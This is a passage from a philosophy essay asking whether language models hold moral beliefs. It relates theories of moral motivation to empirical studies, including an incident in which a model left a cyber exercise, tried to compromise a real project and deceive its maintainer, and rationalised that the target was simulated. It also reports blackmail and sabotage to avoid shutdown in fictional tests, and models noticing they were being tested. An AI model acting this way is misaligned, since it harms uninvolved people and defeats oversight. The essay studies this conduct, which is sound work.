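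Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat such questions as empirical, and researchers have more ways to pursue them in a network. If a model derives its verdicts from a stored principle about deception, altering that principle should change its verdicts on both the half-truth and the lie. If it has stored the two verdicts separately, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other.

When Slocum and colleagues edited models directly, one short statement at a time, the edits often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest. Training on thousands of varied documents worked much better. This suggests that what a model takes to be true about cakes or gravity is spread over many connected states, which fits poorly with the picture of a list of stored sentences.

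A representationalist can accept this by giving up Fodor's inner sentences. A map shows that the hospital is north of the river, that the river is south of the hospital, and that both are west of the station, without a separate mark for each fact. It still represents these facts, and it can be wrong and mislead someone. A model's moral states might be similar. The representationalist would then have to concede to Schwitzgebel that often no exact sentence states what the model believes, but she could still insist that a model with no map-like representation believes nothing about the doctor, however good its answers are.

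## What a moral belief requires beyond an ordinary belief: motivation, feeling and moral concepts

A model could have map-like states for hospitals, rivers and doctors, and so believe a great deal about them, without having any moral beliefs. Judging that the doctor's lie was wrong may take something that judging the hospital to be north of the river doesn't. Michael Smith explained why in *The Moral Problem* (1994), using three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent:

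1. Moral judgments are beliefs.
2. Anyone who makes a moral judgment has some motivation to act on it.
3. Beliefs motivate people only together with desires, and a person can have any belief without having any particular desire.

Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. If judging a lie wrong is just another belief, a person should be able to judge it wrong and not mind telling it, but the second claim rules this out.

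*Externalists* reject the second claim, so for them a moral belief is an ordinary belief about an unusual subject. *Expressivists* reject the first claim and say that moral judgments are more like desires or plans. Smith weakens the second claim and argues that some beliefs bring desires with them, at least in rational people. The requirements for a language model to have moral beliefs therefore differ between these views.

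### Must a moral judgment motivate?

The second claim is *motivational internalism*, the view that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motivation not to do it. Other motives can outweigh it. A nurse who writes the misleading letter because she fears for her job may still have judged it wrong, as long as she was reluctant. But the view still seems too strong, because someone in a deep depression can see that she ought to visit her mother and feel no inclination to go. Smith therefore claims only that a person who judges that she ought to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational.

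Smith's main argument concerns changes of mind. Suppose a nurse has always thought it acceptable to tell patients comforting lies, and a colleague convinces her that it isn't. If she is good and strong-willed, she will become reluctant to tell them. Internalists expect this change, but externalists have to explain it by adding a desire, most obviously a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith objects that such a nurse would care about honesty only because morality requires it, which he considers a kind of fetish. He thinks a good nurse cares about her patients directly. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, an externalist, answers that wanting to do the right thing is a respectable motive and can exist alongside direct concern for people.

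Does a model have motivation in the relevant sense? On Stalnaker's definition of desire, which mentions only dispositions to act, it might. A model would be motivated not to deceive patients if judging a deception wrong made it less likely to carry it out. One could measure the effect of the verdict on conduct as

M = P(does the act | does not judge it wrong) − P(does the act | judges it wrong),

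keeping the model's goals and the difficulty of the task the same. If the hospital's agent wrote the letter 90% of the time when it saw nothing wrong with it, and 20% of the time when it judged the letter wrong, M would be 0.7.

An M of zero would suggest, but not prove, that the verdict doesn't motivate the agent. The verdict might produce a reluctance too weak to change what the agent chooses when its goal is strong. Researchers could test for this by making the goal less important and seeing whether M rises. A large M wouldn't prove internalism either, since an externalist expects the same result from any agent that happens to care about morality.

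### The amoralist

The standard objection to internalism appeals to the *amoralist*, someone who makes moral judgments but is completely indifferent to them. David Brink argued in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that we can easily imagine such a person, and that her question, "Why should I care what morality demands?", deserves an answer. If internalism were true, she would be confused about what her own words meant.

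Smith denies that the amoralist makes moral judgments. He compares her to a woman who has been blind from birth but wears a device that lets her feel, through her skin, which colours things are. She calls tomatoes red as reliably as anyone else. Philosophers disagree about whether she has fully mastered the word "red". Smith thinks her reliability can't settle this, because the dispute is about whether mastery also requires colour experiences. Similarly, the amoralist's reliable use of "wrong" can't show that she has mastered the word if mastery also requires motivation. On this view, she uses "wrong" to mean roughly "what other people call wrong".

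The comparison fits a language model that answers moral questions consistently well. Such a model applies "wrong" reliably, but its critics suspect that it learned to do so in an unusual way and lacks what normally goes with the word.

Svavarsdóttir's "Moral Cognitivism and Motivation" (1999) gives a more ordinary example of the amoralist. Virginia, who has taken risks to help a stranger facing political persecution, tells Patrick that he is morally obliged to help another such stranger, which he could do with almost no risk or trouble to himself. He agrees but says he can't be bothered, and he shows no regret afterwards. One explanation is that Patrick judges that he ought to help but doesn't care. Another is that he is insincere or doesn't understand. Svavarsdóttir argues that an internalist who rules out the first explanation in advance needs to justify doing so, because it fits everything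 we observe.

A model that condemns the letter and then writes it could be like Patrick. But the case for calling Patrick's judgment sincere depends on what we already assume about him: that he is a person with beliefs, understands moral talk and has nothing to gain by agreeing. We can't assume all this about a model trained to give answers that raters like.

Some internalists allow for cases like Patrick's. On the communal version that Jon Tresan discusses in "The Challenge of Communal Internalism" (2009), a judgment counts as moral only if it belongs to a practice in which such judgments generally motivate people, but a particular member of the community can be unmoved. Language models fit this version much more easily, because human moral talk does motivate people and models learned their moral talk from it. But communal internalism leaves open whether a model is a member of the practice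 or only copies it.

### Roskies's patients

Adina Roskies argued in "Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?" (2003) that amoralists exist, citing people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region behind the eyes. The best-known patient, called EVR, had been a successful accountant before a brain tumour and the surgery to remove it. Afterwards he kept his high intelligence but lost his job, his savings and two marriages. In laboratory tests he reasoned about moral dilemmas at least as well as other people. Patients like him also don't show the small change in sweating that emotionally charged pictures produce in most people. Roskies took this as a sign that their moral judgments don't move them.

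She added that these patients learned moral words in the ordinary way, years before their injuries, and still use them correctly, so it would be odd to say they have forgotten what "wrong" means.

Internalists have several replies. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) argue that sweating is a poor measure of motivation and that the tests asked about hypothetical cases, mostly about what someone else should do. A patient may judge correctly that a man in a story ought to keep his promise, yet fail to judge, when the time comes, that he ought to keep his own. Michael Cholbi (2006) doubts that we should ascribe a moral belief to a patient based on what he says if his conduct suggests otherwise. Smith's own version of internalism can also accommodate the case, because the patients manage their money and careers as badly as their obligations, and so look practically irrational in general.

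Roskies anticipated the last reply. If "rational" just means "motivated by one's judgments", Smith's claim is trivially true, so he needs an independent account of rationality. However, the patients' judgments are less normal than she supposed. Koenigs, Young and colleagues found in 2007 that such patients were unusually willing to approve of harming one person to save several when the harm was direct and upsetting. The brain damage therefore alters some judgments as well as motivation, which makes the patients a weaker example of intact judgment without motivation.

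### If moral judgments are plans or attitudes

Expressivists think that a person who calls the doctor's lie wrong is expressing an attitude towards it, so they reject the approach of first looking for a moral belief and then asking whether it motivates. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Simon Blackburn distinguishes such attitudes from mere dislikes by how far they extend to what other people do and think. Someone who dislikes coffee doesn't mind if other people drink it, but someone who thinks the lie was wrong opposes anyone's telling it, opposes tolerating it, and wants others to share her opposition.

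Allan Gibbard's version suits machines better because it gives plans a larger role. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he says that to conclude that one ought to do something is to plan to do it, and that people make such plans even for situations they will never face. A person can decide what to do if she is Caesar at the Rubicon, or a doctor who dreads telling a patient bad news. Judging an act morally wrong is more complicated, because Gibbard ties wrongness to guilt and anger. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he held that to call the doctor's lie wrong is to accept norms under which she should feel guilty and others may resent what she did.

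To make a moral judgment of this kind, a model would need:

- **A settled plan.** It rules out misleading the patient if it is ever in the doctor's place, and this affects what it does when it is asked to write the letter.
- **Consistency between plans.** If it is against lying to patients and against getting someone else to do what it may not do itself, it is also against getting a nurse to tell the lie.
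- **A stance on other people's conduct.** It treats the lie as something to object to when a doctor tells it, even if the doctor sees nothing wrong with it.

The second requirement is related to a difficulty Peter Geach raised for expressivism in 1965. Someone can say "if the lie was wrong, the half-truth was wrong too" without opposing either, so "wrong" can't always express opposition. Expressivists answer that the conditional commits a person to a combination of attitudes, so she can't consistently condemn the lie and accept the half-truth. A model that draws such inferences correctly meets part of this requirement, but externalists and everyone else would expect the same inferences from it.

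The first requirement, motivation, is the demanding one, and it changes what researchers should look for inside a network. An externalist would see good evidence of moral belief in a probe showing that the network marks "the lie was wrong" as true in the same way as "Paris is in France". An expressivist would be more interested in a state that works like a goal and steers the model away from deceiving people. Blackburn accepts calling such an attitude a moral belief in everyday speech, and much of his work explains why expressivists may talk that way. On his view, a model with this attitude could have moral beliefs in the only sense in which people have them.

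Gibbard also distinguishes accepting a norm from being in the grip of one. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, many people gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue. Gibbard suggests that they accepted a norm against hurting people, meaning they would have defended it in discussion, but were in the grip of norms of cooperation and obedience. An agent that condemns the letter but writes it when instructed would fit this description. An expressivist could then say that the agent makes a moral judgment, if the norm it defends in discussion governs its actions at least when nobody is giving it orders.

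### Feeling

Jesse Prinz sets a stronger condition in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). He argues that someone who judges an act wrong has a sentiment about it, which is a disposition to feel emotions such as guilt if she does the act and anger if someone else does. If these emotions have to be conscious, this condition raises the same problem as Schwitzgebel's wide dispositionalism.

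Some evidence that feelings shape human moral judgments comes from stories about offensive but harmless acts. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people in Brazil and the United States about a family that ate its dog after a car had killed it. How much the act would bother people was a better predictor of whether they condemned it than how harmful they thought it was. Later experiments by Haidt and others found *moral dumbfounding*, in which people keep condemning such acts after running out of reasons.

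*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* applies this method to OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people do and were less inclined to say someone should prevent them. As in people, how bothersome an act seemed predicted how wrong the models judged it, but how harmful it seemed did not.

This pattern is evidence that a feeling produces the verdict in people, but it is much weaker evidence of that in a model. People disgusted by such acts wrote both that the acts bothered them and that the acts were wrong, so a model trained on their writing would connect the two even if nothing bothered it. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* treats the models as lacking emotional experience and concludes that the structure of intuitive moral judgment can come from language alone. If so, this structure can't show that a model meets Prinz's condition.

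### Whether the model's "wrong" means wrong

A model might also lack moral beliefs because the word "wrong" in its output means something other than morally wrong. If the word meant "widely condemned", for example, the model's statement that the lie was wrong would be a claim about public opinion.

R. M. Hare showed in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that the meaning of a moral word doesn't depend only on which things people apply it to. He imagined a missionary among cannibals who use a certain word for people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. The missionary uses "good" for people who are meek and collect none. If the cannibals use their word to commend people, it still translates as "good", and they and the missionary disagree about who is good.

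Robert Williams explains how this can be so in "Normative Reference Magnets" (2018). A *reference magnet* is something that a word tends to pick out even when speakers make many mistakes in using it. Williams starts from the kind of radical interpretation that Lewis described, and his argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The correct interpretation of a thinker is the one that makes her most reasonable, meaning that her beliefs, actions and attitudes respond well to the reasons she has.
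2. The concept of wrongness has a distinctive role. When someone judges that an act was wrong and sees no excuse for it, she blames the person who did it.
3. It is reasonable to blame people for acting wrongly. It is not reasonable to blame them merely for doing something unpopular.
4. So the interpretation that makes her most reasonable takes her concept to pick out wrongness.

The third step is a moral claim, and Williams openly relies on it. His explanation therefore won't persuade someone who doubts that any acts are really wrong.

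According to this argument, a model's concept can pick out what is wrong, and not just what is widely condemned, even if its verdicts follow majority opinion in every case and a probe can't separate the two. The concept picks out wrongness if it has the right connection to blame. The model is then sometimes mistaken about what is wrong, as a conformist is, rather than reliably right about what is unpopular.

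But a model's concept may not have this role. Part of the role is easy to test. If the model is told that someone had threatened the doctor's children unless she lied, it should blame her less, or not at all, but still judge that the lie would have been wrong without the threat. Strong models probably pass, but this only shows how the words "wrong" and "blame" are connected in what the model writes. In people, blame also affects how they treat someone. The hospital's agent would come closer to blaming the doctor if, after discovering her lie, it began to check what she told other patients against their records, and if it treated her differently from a doctor who had made an honest mistake.

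If a model's "wrong" has no such role, the word might still get its meaning from the people who wrote the training data, just as a photocopied name refers to whoever the original writer had in mind. The model's verdict would then be about wrongness, but that would not give the model the concept of its own that it needs to believe the verdict.

### A model that attacked a real person

Most of these conditions concern what a model does, and in 2026 researchers directly compared the judgments and conduct of several strong models. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in breaking into a simulated computer network. The model went outside the exercise and tried to compromise a real software project and deceive its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. This caused no real-world harm, according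 to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The model had internet access and was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full record of the work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and edited it in up to 16 places, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet connection was real. Starting from each edited summary, they let Mythos 5 continue the task in some runs, and in others they stopped and asked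 it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is close to the case of the nurse who changes her mind about comforting lies. The researchers changed what the model would say about the act and checked whether its behavior changed too, which is also what M measures. For Mythos 5, M was about zero, at least for the edits that only supplied facts, while the explicit ban had a large effect. So a prohibition changed the model's behavior much more than evidence that someone would get hurt did.

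There are other ways to explain the gap. While attacking, Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, and deceiving a simulated person may not be wrong, so its failure could have been factual rather than moral. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that its grounds for this claim were poor. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI character because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. They describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of finishing the task.

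The questions also weren't quite moral questions. A model can say that an attack would harm a real person and is out of scope without saying that it is wrong, although few people would accept the first two claims and deny the third. The wording affected the results for other models. Six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said that attacking would cause harm, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and conduct was clear in just three: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

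A second experiment tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. The table shows the share of runs in which each model attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Attempted the final stage | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
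| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model's reasons for holding back from an attack matter as much as how often it holds back. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both held back every time, but GPT-5.5 did so mainly because the attack looked difficult, and a moral belief would not explain that.

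The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, and for reasons that sound moral. But they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools' outputs were fabricated, so it may have thought nobody could get hurt.

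### Teaching a model to give advice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the opposite result on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The model sometimes behaved badly when a fictional scenario gave it a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. It might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a rival's research, or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

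The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted. The rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant in these conversations had nothing to gain and no tools to misuse, but the training cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero, using one twenty-eighth as much text as the most effective set of temptation examples. Training on advice also gave the best results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, while training on cases like the test did little to reduce misbehaviour in general.

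So learning to give better verdicts about other people's conduct improved the model's own, which is hard to explain if verdicts and conduct are unrelated. The details suggest that training changed how the model reasoned by default, rather than what it knew about ethics, and that this carried over to its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4 had itself drafted the advice and then rewritten it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. A model that misbehaved in about a fifth of the tests could therefore already write excellent advice when it had the relevant text to work from.

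It is unclear how far the effect extends. By May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues had applied these methods to every Claude model released from Opus 4.5 onwards. Mythos 5 appeared shortly afterwards and probably had similar training, yet it attacked a stranger's project during a cybersecurity exercise. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The motive that training produces may also be specific to one character. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

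### Condemning an act and helping with it

In the second part of the dead-dog study, GPT-5 worked as an agent and users asked it for help with acts of the same harmless but offensive kind. GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but often helped with them. In a control scenario where the user stated a malicious purpose, it always refused.

The researchers take this as evidence that the model doesn't reliably turn moral evaluation into action. But helping someone with an act is different from doing it. A vegetarian who thinks eating meat is wrong may still tell a guest where the butcher is, because she thinks the guest should decide for himself. GPT-5's behaviour would be reasonable if it held that people may do offensive things that hurt nobody. To rule this out, the researchers would have to ask the model whether it would be wrong to help, as well as whether the act is wrong. The hospital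 letter avoids this problem because the agent itself would be deceiving the patient.

### What the findings mean on each theory

| Finding | Internalism | Externalism | Expressivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 attacked as often when it would say that attacking was harmful | Either it made no moral judgment while acting, or it was practically irrational | It may have judged the attack wrong and cared more about the task | Its answers expressed no settled plan against attacking, and at most a norm that it accepts in discussion |
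| Training Claude Sonnet 4 to give advice improved its conduct | This is what one would expect if the training produced real moral judgments | The training may have produced moral beliefs, concern about acting on them, or both | The training strengthened an attitude that both its advice and its conduct express |
| GPT-5 condemned harmless taboo acts and helped with them | It counts against a moral judgment only if GPT-5 would also say that helping was wrong | It is compatible with sincere moral belief | Being against an act need not include being against helping with it |

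Mythos 5 resembles Roskies's patients in that it answered well when asked but behaved badly when it had to act. The internalist replies apply here too. Kennett and Fine would ask whether the model made the moral judgment at the time, and the evidence suggests that it often didn't. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the replay runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. But written reasoning is an incomplete record. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so a newer model could make a judgment that doesn't appear in the text.

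Smith could say that Mythos 5 was practically irrational, and he would have the independent evidence that Roskies asked for, because a system that accepts any argument that lets it continue is reasoning badly by anyone's standard. But this defence allows only that the model may have made a moral judgment, and gives no reason to think it did. We have such a reason in EVR's case, because he used moral words with normal motivation for decades before his illness.

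Externalists have the least trouble with these results, but they can't ignore conduct, because ordinary beliefs guide action too. If a model says that the maintainer is a real person but acts throughout as if he weren't, we can doubt that it has even this factual belief, and there is little reason to ask whether it has a moral one.

The letter would make a cleaner experiment than any of these, because the agent has read the patient's record and so knows that the letter is false, and because its verdict and its conduct concern the same act. Researchers could ask the agent for its verdict mid-task, just before telling it to write the letter, and vary how much the rest of the task depends on obeying. Suppose the agent condemned the letter each time but wrote it as readily as an agent that saw nothing wrong with it, even when the rest of the task didn't depend on obeying. Most internalists and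 expressivists would deny that it believed the letter was wrong. An externalist could still say that it did, if it passed the other tests for belief, but would also say that it should not be allowed to write to patients.

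## How much moral verdicts change with the prompt

Before comparing a model's verdict on the letter with what it does, researchers need to know how steady the verdict is. A model might condemn the doctor's lie for one user and excuse it for another who tells the story differently. Estimates of how often verdicts change range from almost never to more than half the time, largely because researchers vary different things and count the changes differently. Researchers need to measure six kinds of change separately.

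| What changes | In the diagnosis example |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same prompt again | Two users paste in exactly the same question |
| Surface wording | "Physician" replaces "doctor", or the story mentions the weather |
| Narrative perspective | The doctor tells the story herself, or a neutral narrator tells it |
| Answer format | The model must pick a label before explaining, or may answer however it likes |
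| Added argument or pressure | The doctor adds that all her colleagues think she did the right thing |
| A character to play | The system prompt sets the model up as a cynical old surgeon |

Rerunning a prompt or swapping in a synonym changes nothing of moral importance, so the model's verdict should stay the same, but a good argument should sometimes change it. If a model excuses a lie when told to play a surgeon, it may only be following instructions.

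### Flip rate and noise floor

The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that change when researchers change the prompt in a specified way. The *noise floor* is the share that change when they run the same prompt again. A flip rate means little without a noise floor, because some of the verdicts may have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

Let pᵢ be the probability that a model gives verdict *i* on a single run. Two independent runs both give verdict *i* with probability pᵢ², so they disagree with probability

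D = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

Suppose a model is asked the same question many times and calls the doctor's lie wrong in 95% of its answers and permissible in 5%. The chance that two of its answers differ is D = 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²) = 9.5%. If its answers about the patient's waiver split 60/40, D = 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 48%. A researcher who asked about the waiver once, reworded the question and asked again would then see the verdict flip 48% of the time even if the rewording had no effect. If the model always gave the same answer to the same wording, every flip would be due to the rewording.

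Even after subtracting the noise floor, the flip rate can understate the effect of a rewording. If a rewording changes the probability of each verdict i from pᵢ to qᵢ, the chance of a flip is 1 − Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ. A rewording that turned the 60/40 split into 40/60 would reverse the model's usual answer about the waiver, yet the flip rate would rise only from 48% to 52%. A better method is to run each version many times and compare how often each verdict comes up.

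Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the random variation in a model's answers, but it can hide a near tie between two verdicts. A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 51% will then output "wrong" every time, and a trivial rewording that lowers the probability to 49% will reverse every answer.

### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. It uses 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that it needed more information.

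A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three versions made surface edits, such as changing the time of day, and two changed the perspective. The other six added a persuasion cue, such as a statement that the narrator's friends agree with her. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found the central conflict intact in all of them, though one saw unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

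Four models made about 129,000 judgments of the rewritten posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared each judgment with the model's most common verdict over three runs of the original post. On a smaller sample, they changed only the instructions, by asking for the explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions into the system prompt, or letting the model respond freely without instructions. The table gives the flip rates and the share of original posts on which three runs did not all agree.

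| Model | Surface edits | Perspective | Persuasion cues | Three runs not unanimous | Explanation first | Instructions moved | Free-form advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
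| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

Surface edits probably have a small effect on verdicts, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they do little more than a rerun would. They compare the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits with a noise floor of 8.3%, but the 8.3% comes from three runs, which have more chances to differ than two. If there are two possible verdicts with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, three runs fail to be unanimous with probability 3p(1 − p), while two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The two-run noise floor is therefore about two-thirds of 8.3%, or 5.5%, and a single run differs from the majority of three even less often. The effect of surface edits is clearest in GPT-4.1, whereas noise could explain most or all of DeepSeek V3's flips.

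**Perspective.** Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts. However, a first-person version that only removed the references to Reddit flipped 21.3% without changing the narrator. Both versions also gave the models new labels to choose from, such as "at fault" instead of "the asshole", and a person can easily be one without being the other. Much of the 24.3% flip rate may therefore come from the changed question, with the change of narrator adding perhaps six points.

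Persuasion cues flipped verdicts only about three percentage points more often than surface edits did, but they shifted verdicts in consistent directions. When the narrator said other people thought she was wrong, the share of verdicts blaming her alone rose by 4.3 points. When she insisted she had done nothing wrong, that share rose by 1.9 points, the opposite of what flattery would produce. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models initially returned a verdict that no one was at fault. After Gemini replaced his closing question with a claim of innocence, three of the four blamed him.

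**Order and placement of instructions.** The rates of about 23% come from 100 original posts, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose to represent four verdicts equally. In the full set, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable. The sample therefore contains many more borderline cases, and its noise floor is probably well above that of the full set. Noise is still unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's 39%, because GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the four models on reruns.

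The 55% figure for free-form advice is the least reliable. A model given only the story often gives advice without blaming anyone, so a second model had to sort the answers into the five verdicts. The second model matched two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time, while the raters matched each other 68% of the time. It agreed with them much better on whether an answer blamed the narrator at all, and on that question the answers shifted strongly toward clearing the narrator. In the larger sample, which included rewritten posts, 775 free-form answers cleared a narrator whom the model had blamed when it had to choose a label, and only 100 blamed a narrator it had cleared.

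### Clear cases and borderline cases

Models changed their verdicts most often in ambiguous cases. When a model first blamed the other party, its verdict changed 8.9% of the time. The rate was 29.8% when it first blamed the narrator, 50.6% when it blamed everyone, and 54.0% when it blamed no one.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give a second figure for "no one at fault", an "overall" flip rate of 30.2%, which they mention once and don't reconcile with the 54.0%. The 54.0% is better documented, since it appears twice in their breakdown by original verdict. But that breakdown doesn't fit the average of 12.4% for all rewritten posts. If 55.6% of verdicts flip at a rate of 8.9% and the rest at 29.8% or more, the average would be at least 18%. They must therefore have counted flips differently in the breakdown, and its ranking of the verdicts is more trustworthy than its exact percentages.

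A separate analysis by van Nuenen and Sachdeva supports the ranking. They ran the original versions of 200 posts through each model 15 times. They took the verdict from one run as the reference and used the variation among the other 14 to predict which verdicts would flip after the post was rewritten. Posts with more varied verdicts flipped more often, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. So a model that gives the same verdict on the doctor's lie in every rerun will probably keep it when the case is reworded, while its verdict on the waiver may be much less steady.

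### Rewording in newer models

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Ten of the 100 scenarios came in two wordings with the same meaning, and every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten. Madur also ran each prompt three times. The verdicts differed between runs on zero to seven of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and its settings.

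Ten pairs are too few to show much, however. If a model's verdicts match on all ten, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true flip rate still extends up to 31%, and if they match on nine, it extends up to 45%. A model that flipped on 24% of rewordings, about the rate for changes of perspective in the Reddit study, would match on nine or ten pairs about a quarter of the time. Pooling the five models gives 48 matches out of 50 without thinking, which is more encouraging, but all five were tested on the same ten pairs.

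How often a verdict changes also depends on how many answers the model can choose from. Madur counted only changes in a model's yes-or-no judgment. In the Reddit study, 42% of the flips after rewriting were between two verdicts that both blamed the narrator or both cleared her, and a yes-or-no question would have missed most of those. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) used a seven-point scale, and its results look much less stable. Wang and Koch reworded a fifth of their 78 dilemmas twice. A model's most likely answer was the same in all three wordings for only 50 to 75% of those dilemmas. But the models still ranked the dilemmas in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.87, so many of the changes were probably small moves along the scale.

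*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports contradiction rates of up to 78% in tests of three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers varied the moral tension in the prompts as well as the style, and looked for contradictions between logical statements extracted from the answers. The rates therefore don't measure how often rewording alone changes a verdict, and they provide little evidence about larger models.

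### Thinking before answering

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found little sign that extended reasoning makes a model's verdicts depend less on how the question is asked. They compared models with and without extended reasoning on three formats: verdict first, explanation first, and instructions in the system prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three formats on 69.2% of texts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so on 61.3% of texts, compared with 58.6% for V3. The gap between OpenAI's o3-mini (78.4%) and GPT-4.1 (58.9%) was much larger, but those are different models, so it may have nothing to do with reasoning.

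When the models double-checked their reasoning in all three formats, their verdicts agreed across the formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never double-checked it. Hard cases probably cause both the double-checking and the instability.

Among the newer models Madur tested, turning thinking on changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The models more often changed the moral theory they named as their reason, on 9 to 19% of scenarios. Claude's low rate of change is hard to interpret because it averaged only 33 thinking tokens, compared with Qwen's 2,639.

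### The same dilemma in another language

A good translation changes every word of a dilemma but keeps its facts. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave nine models English and Chinese versions of 847 Reddit dilemmas and 1,048 Chinese ones. They also varied the language the models wrote their reasoning in. In one dilemma, wealthy parents won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

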